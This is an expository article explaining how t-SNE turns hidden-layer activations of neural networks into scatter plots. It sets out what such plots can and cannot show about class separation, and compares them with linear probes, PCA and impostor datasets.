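# Reading t-SNE plots of hidden layers in multimodal networks, and what the plots cannot show

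## How t-SNE turns a hidden layer into a picture

t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding (t-SNE) is a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a scatter plot, usually in two dimensions. Its input is a set of points, each with dozens or thousands of coordinates. Its output is a position in the plane for every point, and points with similar coordinates tend to land close together. Biologists use it to look at the gene activity of single cells. Machine-learning researchers use it to look inside neural networks, where the coordinates are numbers that the network computes on the way from an input to an answer. If inputs of different classes form separate islands in the plot, researchers often conclude that the network has learned to tell the classes apart. Some networks take in several kinds of input at once, such as words and sound, and there a researcher may go further and credit one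 kind of input with the separation. Whether a plot can support such conclusions depends on what t-SNE keeps of the data and what it discards, and a handful of formulas settle most of that.

In *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding*, Hinton and Roweis (2002) proposed turning the distances between data points into probabilities of being neighbors, then looking for a low-dimensional arrangement with nearly the same probabilities. Their method, SNE, was hard to optimize and tended to crush points together in the middle of the plot. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) simplified the quantity to minimize and replaced one of SNE's two probability curves with Student's t-distribution, which is where the "t" comes from.

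### A network with two modalities

A small network might sort voicemail messages into urgent and not urgent, using the transcript and the recording of each message. A modality is one type of input, so this network has two, text and audio. One branch turns the transcript into a list of 64 numbers, and another turns the recording into a list of 32 numbers that vary with pitch, loudness and pace.

Fusion is the step where a network combines its modalities. Here the network joins the two lists end to end and feeds the resulting 96 numbers to a layer of 50 units. Each unit has 96 weights, learned in training. It multiplies each number by the corresponding weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A final layer turns the 50 outputs into one score for "urgent" and one for "not urgent".

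A hidden layer, or intermediate layer, is any layer between a network's input and its output. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called the input's activation vector at that layer. In the fusion layer of the voicemail network, a calm report of a burst pipe and a shouted birthday greeting each have their own activation vector of 50 numbers. Each of these numbers can depend on both the text and the audio, because each unit receives all 96 incoming numbers.

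Two thousand messages give a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. t-SNE replaces it with a table of 2,000 rows and two columns, which a researcher can plot. Standard t-SNE computes the Euclidean distances between rows of the first table and then makes no further use of its columns. The distance between two messages is the square root of the sum of their 50 squared differences, so two messages that differ by 2 in only the first unit are as far apart as two that differ by 2 in only the fortieth.

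### From distances to affinities

Write $x_i$ for the activation vector of message $i$. t-SNE first gives every other message $j$ a probability of being a neighbor of $i$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The numerator is the height at $x_j$ of a bell curve (a Gaussian) centered on $x_i$. The denominator makes the probabilities for all the other messages add up to 1, and a message is never its own neighbor. The width of the bell curve, $\sigma_i$, is called the bandwidth of point $i$, and the probabilities depend heavily on it.

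Three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 5, show how much the bandwidth matters. From the point at 0, one neighbor is at distance 1 and the other at distance 5. With a bandwidth of 1, the Gaussian's heights at those distances are $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ and $e^{-12.5} \approx 0.000004$, so the nearer neighbor gets almost all the probability. With a bandwidth of 5, the heights are $e^{-0.02} \approx 0.98$ and $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38. The farther neighbor now has a substantial probability, although the points haven't moved.

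Users of t-SNE do not set the bandwidths themselves. They choose a single number, the perplexity, and for each point the program searches for the bandwidth that produces it. Perplexity is two raised to the power of the entropy of the point's neighbor probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

A point that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of 30, so the perplexity setting is roughly the number of neighbors each point has. In the small example, the point at 0 has a perplexity of about 1 with bandwidth 1 and about 1.94 with bandwidth 5, close to the maximum of 2.

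Every point must reach the same perplexity, so bandwidths adapt to the local density of the data, with narrow curves for points in crowded regions and wide ones for isolated points. If the user sets the perplexity to 1.94 for the points at 0, 1 and 5 on the line, the point at 0 needs a bandwidth of 5, the point at 1 needs about 3.95 and the point at 5 needs about 3.06. Because each point has only two neighbors, fixing the perplexity also fixes how the probability is split between them. All three points assign about 0.62 to their nearer neighbor and 0.38 to the farther one, even though the nearer neighbor is four units away for the point at 5 and one unit away for the point at 0.

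The next step makes the probabilities symmetric. For $n$ points, the affinity of a pair in the data is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

and the affinities of all ordered pairs add up to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this average with outliers in mind. Had they used one common bandwidth, a point far from everything would have had tiny affinities with all the others, and its place in the plot would hardly have mattered to the result. Under the average, each point's affinities sum to more than $1/2n$, so every point has some pull. On the line, the affinities come to about 0.206 for the points at 0 and 1, 0.167 for those at 1 and 5, and 0.127 for those at 0 and 5. The distances were 1, 4 and 5. A fivefold difference in distance has become a difference in affinity of about 1.6 to 1.

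The example exaggerates the effect because each message has only two possible neighbors, and a perplexity of 1.94 counts both almost fully. With 2,000 messages and a perplexity of 30, most pairs have affinities near zero. Even then, the affinities reflect which messages are close relative to others nearby, and only loosely how far apart they are.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how sensitive the picture is to the perplexity. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered the results fairly robust and recommended values between 5 and 50; they used 40 in their own experiments. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) were more cautious in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*. They drew 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters, and at a perplexity of 2 the plot seemed to show dramatic clusters. That value is below the recommended range, but some of their other examples,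 discussed below, are misleading even within it.

### Arranging the points in the plane

The method now needs an affinity for each pair of points in the plot. Writing $y_i$ for the position of message $i$ in the plane, it uses

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

This is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. SNE had used a Gaussian here too and suffered from what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem, which is that a plane has too little room. Eleven points can be equidistant in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. A ten-dimensional ball has 1,024 times the volume of a ball half as wide, whereas a disc has only four times the area of a disc half as wide, so points at a moderate distance have to be placed too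 far out. In SNE, many weak attractions then pulled these points back to the center and closed the gaps between natural clusters.

The t-distribution falls slowly, so t-SNE can place moderately dissimilar points far apart, which gives clusters clear borders. If a pair's affinity, before normalization, should be one hundredth of the maximum, the two points would sit about 2.1 units apart in the plot under SNE's Gaussian, but almost 10 units apart under the t-distribution. Some of the white space that makes a t-SNE plot readable therefore comes from the choice of curve, and a reader cannot take the width of a gap as a measurement of the data.

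To compare the two sets of affinities, t-SNE uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

$C$ is zero when the affinities in the plot equal those in the data, and the program looks for positions that make it small. Separating neighbors increases $C$ more than placing distant points together, so t-SNE mainly keeps near neighbors close. If two points are neighbors in the data but far apart in the plot, with $p_{ij} = 0.1$ and $q_{ij} = 0.01$, the pair adds 0.23 to the sum (with natural logarithms). If the values are swapped, so that distant points appear close together, the pair contributes −0.023. Such a pair increases $C$ only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and a higher affinity for distant points leaves less for real neighbors.

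To lower $C$, the program moves all the points in small steps against the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j \left(p_{ij} - q_{ij}\right)\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}\left(y_i - y_j\right)$$

Each term acts like a spring between two points. If $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$, the pair is too far apart in the plot and the step pulls the points together; if $q_{ij}$ is larger, the step pushes them apart. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) splits the sum into an attraction, which contains $p_{ij}$, and a repulsion, which contains $q_{ij}$. The attraction matters mainly between neighbors in the data, while the repulsion acts between all pairs of points and depends only on the plot. The layout settles when the two forces balance.

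Two practical choices influence where that happens. One is early exaggeration, in which the program multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant for the first steps, strengthening the attraction. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. The default factor is 12 in *TSNE*, the implementation in the widely used Python library scikit-learn. Natural clusters contract into tight clumps with empty space around them, so whole clumps can move past one another toward a better overall arrangement. The program then returns to the true affinities, and the clumps expand. Exaggeration doesn't change the final objective, but it can change which solution the program finds.

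The other choice is the starting position. In the 2008 procedure, all points start in a tiny random cloud around the center. $C$ has many local minima, arrangements that no small step can improve, so different random starts can produce different plots. Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledged this and reported that the quality of the solutions varied little from run to run, but solutions of equal quality can still look different. When Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a trefoil knot at a perplexity of 2, two runs produced a closed loop and three broke the loop in different ways. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs agreed, apart from rotations and reflections. Since version 1.2, scikit-learn has by default started from a principal component analysis of the data, a linear projection that gives the same start each time. This makes the layout more consistent, but five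 matching plots from the same start are weaker evidence than five from independent starts.

t-SNE can place the three points from the line in the plane as a triangle with sides of 1 (between the points at 0 and 1), about 1.21 (between 1 and 5) and about 1.49 (between 0 and 5). This triangle reproduces their three affinities exactly, so $C$ is zero, its minimum, even though the original points lay on a straight line at distances of 1, 4 and 5. Some triangles of other sizes and proportions also make $C$ zero. With thousands of activation vectors, t-SNE minimizes the same objective, but in general no plot reproduces all their affinities exactly.

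### What a position in the plot means

The program places the 2,000 messages without using their urgency labels, and the researcher colors the dots afterward. Van der Maaten and Hinton did the same with their own data, and scikit-learn's t-SNE ignores any labels it is given. Because the network trained on the labels, they shaped the activation vectors, but they affect the dots' positions only through those vectors. If the colors form separate islands, that is some evidence that near neighbors in the layer tend to share a label.

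For well-behaved data this evidence can be good. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted 6,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and obtained ten almost cleanly separated groups, one per digit. They also measured how well neighborhoods were preserved, using a variant of t-SNE that computes affinities from random walks through all 60,000 images in the collection. A classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbor had an error rate of 5.75% on the original pixels and 5.13% on the two plot coordinates, so the plot preserved neighborhoods well enough for this task. The groups were less clear for a set of photographs of 40 people, ten of each. Some people's pictures split into two clusters, usually because the head faced another way in some of them or the person had put on glasses. The plot grouped photographs by pixel similarity, which only partly matched identity.

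The axes of a t-SNE plot carry no information. $C$ depends only on distances within the plot, so, as Li and Mossel note, any rotation or reflection of a best solution is another best solution. A cluster's position to the right or left of another, or at the top or bottom of the plot, therefore has no meaning.

Cluster size is just as misleading, because the bandwidths even out differences in density. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on two clusters, one ten times as widely spread as the other, and the two appeared about the same size in the plot. The data were already two-dimensional, so the cause was this adjustment rather than a lack of room. A compact cluster of urgent messages therefore does not show that the voicemail network represents urgent messages more uniformly than the rest.

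The distances between clusters are sometimes meaningful, but a reader cannot tell when. In another test, Wattenberg and colleagues plotted three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this difference at a perplexity of 50, but at lower settings the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing well. Nobody knows the correct spacing for real activation vectors in advance, so nobody can pick the perplexity that shows it.

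A reader also cannot infer an input feature from a dot's position, because the fusion layer mixes text and audio in each unit, the distance calculation pools the 50 units into one number per pair of dots, and the layout's orientation is arbitrary. t-SNE optimizes the positions of all the dots together and supplies no formula for turning a new activation vector into a position, let alone for tracing a position back to a loud voice or the word "burst". If urgent messages formed their own island, it would look the same whether the network had relied on the words, the voice or both. To find out, one has to change or remove inputs and watch the output. Methods based on Shapley values do this by averaging a part's contribution over all orders of adding the parts.

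### Other tools for the same activation vectors

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest common alternative for plotting. It finds the direction in which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A PCA plot shows each point's coordinates along the first two. Each axis is a weighted sum of the layer's units, so one can see which units contribute to it and place new inputs on it. But a flat projection can make separate groups overlap. Li and Mossel use ten equidistant clusters to show how a linear method can fail where t-SNE succeeds. PCA is also often used to prepare data for t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced their images to 30 dimensions with it to save time and suppress noise.

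The most common alternative to t-SNE is Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP), which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018). According to *An Analytical Survey on Recent Trends in High Dimensional Data Visualization* (2021), UMAP first links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbors in a weighted graph, then fits a low-dimensional layout by minimizing the cross-entropy between the graph and the layout, a measure closely related to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Like t-SNE, UMAP builds its picture from near neighbors, and its axes have no meaning of their own.

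Researchers can examine a layer without a picture by training a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, on the layer's activation vectors while leaving the network unchanged. For the voicemail network, the probe would have 50 weights and a constant, and it would classify a message as urgent if the weighted sum plus the constant were above zero. Its accuracy on messages not used in training measures how well a flat boundary in the 50-dimensional space separates the classes. High accuracy means that a linear classifier can extract information about urgency from the layer, though the network may not use that information.

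The silhouette score measures class separation from distances alone. For a point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other points of its own cluster, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$S(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

with $S(i) = 0$ for a point that is alone in its cluster. The score of a whole dataset is the average over its points. It runs from −1 to 1: high values mean that clusters lie far apart compared with their width, values near zero mean hardly any separation, and negative values mean overlap. The "clusters" can be the classes that the labels define. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this score to prove that the strength of clustering in the data cannot be inferred from a t-SNE plot.

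The silhouette score depends a good deal on where one measures it. If the points at 0 and 1 in the earlier example form one cluster and the point at 5 forms another, their scores on the line are 0.80, 0.75 and 0, which average about 0.52. In the triangle that matches their affinities perfectly, the average is about 0.17.

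## Layer-by-layer plots of two image classifiers, checked against probes

A plot of a hidden layer is easiest to judge when someone has measured the same layer in another way. In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) ran t-SNE on successive layers of two image classifiers and trained linear probes at the same layers. Their networks are small by today's standards, but *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still recommends t-SNE for checking whether images of the same class cluster together in a network's feature space.

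### What a linear probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a way to monitor a network at every depth. If $h$ is an input's activation vector at some layer, the probe computes

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights for each class, so $Wh + b$ gives one score per class. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$.

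Alain and Bengio measured probe error in ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection. The error was 99% at the input pixels, 62% after the eleventh of sixteen blocks and 31% after the last. The fall was almost perfectly steady. The training objective applies only to the network's output, so the improvement in the middle layers is a by-product.

Probes do better on later layers even though each layer computes its output from the one before and so cannot add information about the label. A probe measures information in a form that a linear classifier can use, and a layer can improve that form while losing some of the content. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the bytes in its image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the photograph.

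Their experiments also show why a probe needs a baseline. On handwritten digits, the probe's test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in a later layer of a small, untrained network with random weights. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that training produced the separation.

### Clothes, shoes and two kinds of bag

Hoyt and Owen's first network was a VGG model, a plain stack of thirteen convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained it from random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Their second was a ResNet50 that started from weights trained on ImageNet and was then trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 grayscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags, also in ten classes. They examined fifteen layers of the VGG model and the outputs of the ResNet50's sixteen blocks. They kept the software's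 layer numbers, which run to 60 in the VGG model and 177 in the ResNet50.

At each of these layers they trained a probe on 10,000 randomly chosen training images. For the plots, they reduced the activation vectors to their first 50 principal components, then ran t-SNE with the same random seed every time. Using the same seed and number of dimensions makes neighboring plots easier to compare, but plots from a single seed cannot show how much a layout would change with a different one.

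In the Fashion-MNIST plots, drawn from test images, the bags unexpectedly formed two widely separated clusters up to layer 49. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and looked like one by layers 163 to 173. Hoyt and Owen inspected the images and found that the clusters matched a real difference between the bags. One contained purses whose handles stand well above the bag, and the other contained strapless clutches and satchels whose straps lie close to the bag. All of them carry the label "bag", so training doesn't reward the network for keeping them apart.

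The plot was useful here because it suggested a distinction between two kinds of bag that nobody had labeled, and a person could then confirm it by looking at the images. A probe trained on the ten existing classes would probably not have revealed the distinction. Hoyt and Owen could not explain why the gap closed so late in the network.

The plots also roughly showed which classes are hard to tell apart. Trousers were clearly separate from the other classes by layer 17, and the finished network classifies 987 of 1,000 test pictures of trousers correctly. Sandals separated from the other footwear by layer 69, sneakers from ankle boots by layer 101, and upper-body garments only at layer 173. Even then, the plot overstated how well the network distinguishes these garments. The network misclassifies 232 of 1,000 shirts, 221 of them as T-shirts, pullovers, dresses or coats.

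### The probe levels off before the plot does

For CIFAR-10, the plots and the probes differ on where the network makes progress. In the plots, layers 14 and 18 show no separate clouds. Heavily overlapping groups begin to form by layer 30, and cats and dogs are still connected at layer 56. At layer 60, the last layer, ten narrow, bent clusters lie well apart. From the plots alone, a reader would conclude that most of the sorting happens in the second half of the network.

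The probe's accuracy on test images, however, rises up to layer 30 and hardly at all after that. Later layers spread the classes out, but this barely helps a linear classifier. The two measurements therefore differ on how early the layers contain most of what a classifier needs, but both show that cats and dogs are the hardest pair. The network labels 88 of 1,000 cats as dogs and 68 of 1,000 dogs as cats, which together make up about a quarter of its 641 errors on 10,000 test images.

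The picture at layer 60 is clean because this layer is the softmax output, so each activation vector consists of ten probabilities. Suppose that only "cat" and "dog" have appreciable scores for some images. If the cat score leads by 5, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.993, and if it leads by 10, about 0.99995, so two images with considerably different scores end up at nearly the same point. Only images with a very small lead stay in between; a lead of 0.5 gives 0.62 and 0.38. Most images therefore gather near one of ten corners, one for each class.

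In effect, the last plot groups the images by the network's answer, while the colors show the true labels. Wrong answers appear as dots of one color inside a cluster of another, often near its tip. Hoyt and Owen checked some cat images at one end of the dog cluster and found that the network had misclassified them with high confidence. Finding out how often this happens requires counting the errors, because the width of the gap between the two clusters doesn't show it.

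Neither the plots nor the probes measure how much a layer contributes to the final result. Hoyt and Owen mention a Shapley value analysis in which layer 2 mattered most for the network's accuracy among the fifteen layers they studied. A probe at layer 2 is far below the final accuracy, and their CIFAR-10 plots begin at layer 14. The ranking is plausible because every later layer depends on what the early ones compute, so an early layer can be indispensable without separating any classes itself. But the paper gives no numbers and leaves the analysis for another publication, so readers cannot check the ranking.

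### Separable, but not separated in the plot

Two classes are linearly separable in a layer if a flat boundary can divide their activation vectors. They are separated in the plot if there is a visible gap between them, or at least two regions of different color. Neither property guarantees the other. t-SNE plots sometimes show gaps that the data do not contain, and in the CIFAR-10 plots at layer 30, the classes look mixed even though a probe separates them well.

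Suppose points fill a square evenly, with one class in the left half and another in the right. A vertical line separates the classes perfectly, although there is no gap between them. Coloring the points by class would still show the division, but in a t-SNE plot of a layer with many units, the colors can mix even when the classes are separable in the layer itself.

A layer might have 50 units, only one of which distinguishes cats from dogs. That unit's values average 0 for cats and 2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The other 49 units vary with the background, the lighting and so on, each with a standard deviation of 10, and have nothing to do with the class. A probe can put all its weight on the one useful unit, draw the boundary at 1 and classify about 98% of the images correctly. But t-SNE's distances count all 50 units equally. The average squared distance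 is 9,800.5 between two cats and 9,804.5 between a cat and a dog, so a cat's nearest neighbors will be dogs about as often as cats, and the plot will mix the colors.

Reducing the data with PCA first can make the problem worse, because the directions with the most variation may be unrelated to the classes. If the layer had 60 noisy units, the 50 components that Hoyt and Owen kept would most likely exclude the one direction that distinguishes the classes. They ran their probes on the layer's full output but made their plots from only 50 components, so the disagreement at layer 30 may come partly from PCA and partly from t-SNE.

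A larger experiment supports the same explanation without using a two-dimensional plot. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis completed in 2022, Doimo (2025) compared probes with a clustering method that looks for density peaks, where activation vectors crowd together with sparser regions between them. The experiment used a ResNet152 and 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. Probe accuracy rose almost linearly with depth. The density peaks did not correspond to the classes up to layer 142 of 153, then matched them fairly well within a few layers. Doimo points out that a probe has the labels and can divide data of uniform density, whereas the clustering method needs a sparse region to find a border. Readers who look for islands in a t-SNE plot rely on much the same sparse regions.

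Because a probe is trained on the labels, it can overfit them. A straight line can separate any three points that form a triangle, however they are split into two classes, and with enough dimensions a linear boundary can do the same for thousands of points. On the CIFAR-10 training images, Hoyt and Owen's probes reached 100% by layer 18, long before test accuracy stopped improving. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested how often this happens when a probe has few training examples, and found that a linear classifier fitted the training labels without error in 152 of 168 combinations of six datasets and 28 layers. Alain and Bengio warned early on that a probe with too many features could fit even random labels. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore almost no evidence of class separation, which has to be judged by the probe's accuracy on new data.

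### Two comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Or and Azencot (2025), in *Unraveling Hidden Representations*, later paired plots with classifiers in much larger models to detect computer-generated images and sound. They passed real and fake images through CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and audio through ImageBind, which covers several modalities. They then drew t-SNE plots of a first, a middle and a last layer. Real and fake examples were clearly separated in the middle layer and mixed together in the last. Support vector machines, classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin, also did best on the middle layers, so the ranking suggested by the plots was correct.

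The plots were a poor guide to how much information the last layer still contained. In the same paper's comparison of detectors, an earlier method by Ojha and colleagues, which trains a simple classifier on CLIP's last layer, correctly identified 95.5% of real and fake images for BigGAN, one of the generators whose plots looked entangled, even though it was trained on images from a different generator. When Or and Azencot grouped the last layer's vectors into two clusters and gave each cluster a single label, accuracy often dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing. That test used fewer training examples and compressed the vectors first, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, one would expect this gap if a boundary could separate the real and fake images but they didn't form distinct clusters.

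A plot and a probe can also agree. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) gave three language models true and false answers to the same questions and trained probes on every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, the probes did best around layer 14 of 32, and a t-SNE plot of that layer showed distinct clusters of true and false answers. The ratio of the distance between class centers to the spread within classes, measured on the activation vectors themselves, leveled off at about the same depth.

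The agreement is limited, though. The best linear probe was right 82.5% of the time, so "distinct clusters" is a generous description of that layer. The probe's accuracy is more useful for building a detector, but it was measured on only about 80 answers, the fifth of the data that Aiersilan held back for testing.

One remedy, used by the tool described in *ChannelExplorer* (2025), is to cluster the activation vectors in their original space and draw the resulting groups as outlines over the two-dimensional plot. In one of its examples, clusters that overlap in the plot are separable in the original space. In another, a dot that lies far from the rest of its class in the plot still belongs to the same cluster as them in the original space.

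### Projections onto fixed axes

Hoyt and Owen also addressed the problem by using interpretable axes. Unlike a t-SNE layout, PCA axes are reproducible, and new images can be projected onto them. But when Hoyt and Owen projected all of CIFAR-10 onto the first two principal components, the vehicles overlapped heavily. A separate PCA of the four vehicle classes gave a clearer view, but repeating this for every group of interest would be tedious.

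They therefore computed one axis for each class. Let $\tilde X_k$ be the table of activation vectors for class $k$, with the class average subtracted from every row. The class-specific axis is the direction of greatest variation within that class:

$$\theta_k = \underset{\lVert\theta\rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\ \theta^\top \tilde X_k^\top \tilde X_k\, \theta$$

Since $\theta_k$ and $-\theta_k$ fit equally well, they chose the sign that gives the class a higher average along the axis than the data as a whole. Any two of these axes define a scatter plot in which every image, including new ones, has a fixed position. Each axis describes how a class varies internally, which is not the same as the direction that best separates it from the other classes. The axes need not be perpendicular.

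The car and truck axes show how two similar classes separate across the layers of the VGG network. The axes start out nearly parallel and are almost perpendicular by layer 18, although the two clouds of points still overlap there. At layer 30, trucks tend to have positive values on the car axis, but by layer 46 their values are negative. Cars and trucks move in opposite directions between those layers, while planes and ships stay near zero on both axes throughout. A t-SNE plot could show cars and trucks moving apart, but its coordinates could not be compared from one layer to the next.

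A single class-specific axis can also reveal groups within a class. For the bags, the histogram of positions along their axis has two peaks by layer 27, which matches the t-SNE plots. The histogram for the sandals also has two peaks in the middle layers, although t-SNE didn't show two clear groups there. The pictures at the two ends of the sandal axis were of flat and high-heeled sandals. The trousers showed no such division.

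In the last block, where t-SNE draws the bags as a single cluster, the histogram's two peaks have moved close together, but the images at the two ends of the axis still show visibly different kinds of bag. Some of the distinction evidently survives in the activation vectors after it has disappeared from the plot. Alain and Bengio note that a probe's labels need not be those the network was trained on, so a probe could measure how much survives if someone first sorted the bags by hand.

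## Two datasets with the same plot and different class separation

Suppose a t-SNE plot of the voicemail network's fusion layer shows two islands, one of urgent messages and one of all the others. The two classes may not lie far apart in the layer. For any dataset with well-separated clusters, Bergam and colleagues construct a second dataset, which they call an impostor, that gives the same t-SNE plot even though all its points are almost equally far from one another. The proof is short and uses little more than the formula for the affinities.

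### A constant that cancels

Take any set of activation vectors and increase the squared distance between every two points by the same constant $K$. The height of point $i$'s bell curve at neighbor $j$ becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + K}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = e^{-K/2\sigma_i^2}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The new factor depends on $i$'s bandwidth but is the same for every neighbor $j$. It multiplies the numerator of $p_{j|i}$ and each term of the denominator, so it cancels. At any given bandwidth, the probabilities are unchanged and so is the perplexity, so the program's search ends at the same bandwidth as before. All the affinities $p_{ij}$ therefore stay the same. After computing them, t-SNE doesn't use the data again, so it produces the same plot from the same starting positions.

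Four messages, two urgent and two not, are enough to check this by hand. The squared distance is 1 within each class and 9 between classes, $K$ is 1,000, and the bandwidth is 1 throughout.

| | Original | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a class | 1 | 1,001 |
| Squared distance between classes | 9 | 1,009 |
| Probability of the neighbor in the same class | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Probability of each neighbor in the other class | 0.018 | 0.018 |
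| Perplexity | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Silhouette score, $(b-a)/b$ | 0.67 | 0.004 |

In the impostor, the bell curve's heights are tiny, around $10^{-218}$ and $10^{-219}$, but the first is still about 55 times the second, as in the original. The silhouette score uses the distances themselves, which were 1 and 3 in the original and are about 31.6 and 31.8 in the impostor.

Points with the new distances always exist. We can construct them by giving each point its own extra coordinate, equal to $\sqrt{K/2}$ for that point and zero for all others. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{K/2}$ in exactly two of the new coordinates, which adds $K/2 + K/2 = K$ to their squared distance. In the example, the value is $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22.4. Bergam and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a 1938 theorem by Schoenberg about which tables of distances can come from points in Euclidean space, and they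 note that $n$ points never need more than $n-1$ dimensions.

The result is a greater concern for wide layers than for small ones because it depends on the number of dimensions. An impostor of 2,000 messages built this way has 2,000 private coordinates besides the original 50, too many for a layer of 50 units. At most 51 points can be equidistant in 50 dimensions, but the activation vectors of a wide layer can come much closer to being equidistant.

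### Same plot, different data; similar data, different plots

t-SNE also ignores a change of scale. If all distances double, the bandwidths double with them and the affinities don't change. Dividing the impostor's squared distances by 1,005 gives 0.996 and 1.004, so the four messages now form an almost perfectly regular tetrahedron, and their affinities are still those of two well-separated pairs.

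Bergam and colleagues' first theorem combines the two changes. For any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points each, and any fraction, however small, there is another dataset with the same number of points whose average silhouette score is that fraction of the original's. At every perplexity, the two datasets have exactly the same stationary plots. A stationary plot is one where the gradient is zero, so these plots include every local minimum where the program could settle, including the best solution overall. Bergam and colleagues prove similar results for two other measures of clustering, the Calinski-Harabasz and Dunn indices.

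A corollary covers the extreme case, in which an even number of points is split into two equal clusters and the plot shows each cluster as a single dot. This plot has a perfect silhouette score of 1, yet it is optimal for a family of datasets whose own scores take every value between 0 and 1. The first theorem matters more to a reader because it applies to ordinary plots, which have some spread inside each island.

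Another theorem shows that almost identical datasets can produce very different plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, such as five islands and a single ring, there are two datasets that produce them whose corresponding squared distances differ by less than 1%, or by less than any other chosen margin. The proof starts with a dataset behind each plot, adds a large constant to its squared distances and rescales them. This makes the points in each dataset almost equidistant, and the two datasets therefore almost identical, without changing their plots. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 equidistant points, obtaining strikingly different plots by changing the squared distances by no more than about 1%.

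They chose those changes to produce the pictures they wanted, and random changes of the same size would be unlikely to yield five distinct clusters. But the nearly equal distances they started from are common in high-dimensional data, and small differences between such distances can decide the layout.

### An impostor for real cells

Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor for PBMC3k, a dataset of gene activity in single blood cells. The preprocessed version has 2,638 cells and 50 dimensions. Their procedure shrinks all the squared distances until the largest equals a small chosen number, adds 1 to each, and finds coordinates that produce the new distances.

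The t-SNE plots of the real cells and the impostor look essentially the same. To show the difference, Bergam and colleagues drew each dataset's full table of distances as an image. The image for the real cells has distinct blocks. In the impostor's image the blocks are fainter, and its silhouette score is lower. They also drew a dendrogram of each dataset, a tree that merges the closest groups step by step. The trees have corresponding branches because the distances are in the same order in both datasets, but the differences between them are much smaller in the impostor.

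Bergam and colleagues tested whether PCA preprocessing exposes an impostor. They sampled 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, made impostors of various strengths and reduced them with PCA to various numbers of dimensions. The invariance was no longer exact, but they still found series of datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

The algebra of PCA explains both findings. The added distance spreads evenly over all 999 directions that 1,000 points can span, raising the variance along each by $K/2000$. The original directions still have the most variance, so PCA keeps them and discards most of what was added. The added variance also makes the weaker directions somewhat stronger than they were, so the match is imperfect. If two clusters of 500 points have the squared distances from the table, 1,001 and 1,009, the variance is about 2.5 along the line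 joining their centers and about 0.5 in every other direction. A PCA plot of this impostor would show the two clusters clearly, although its silhouette score is 0.004.

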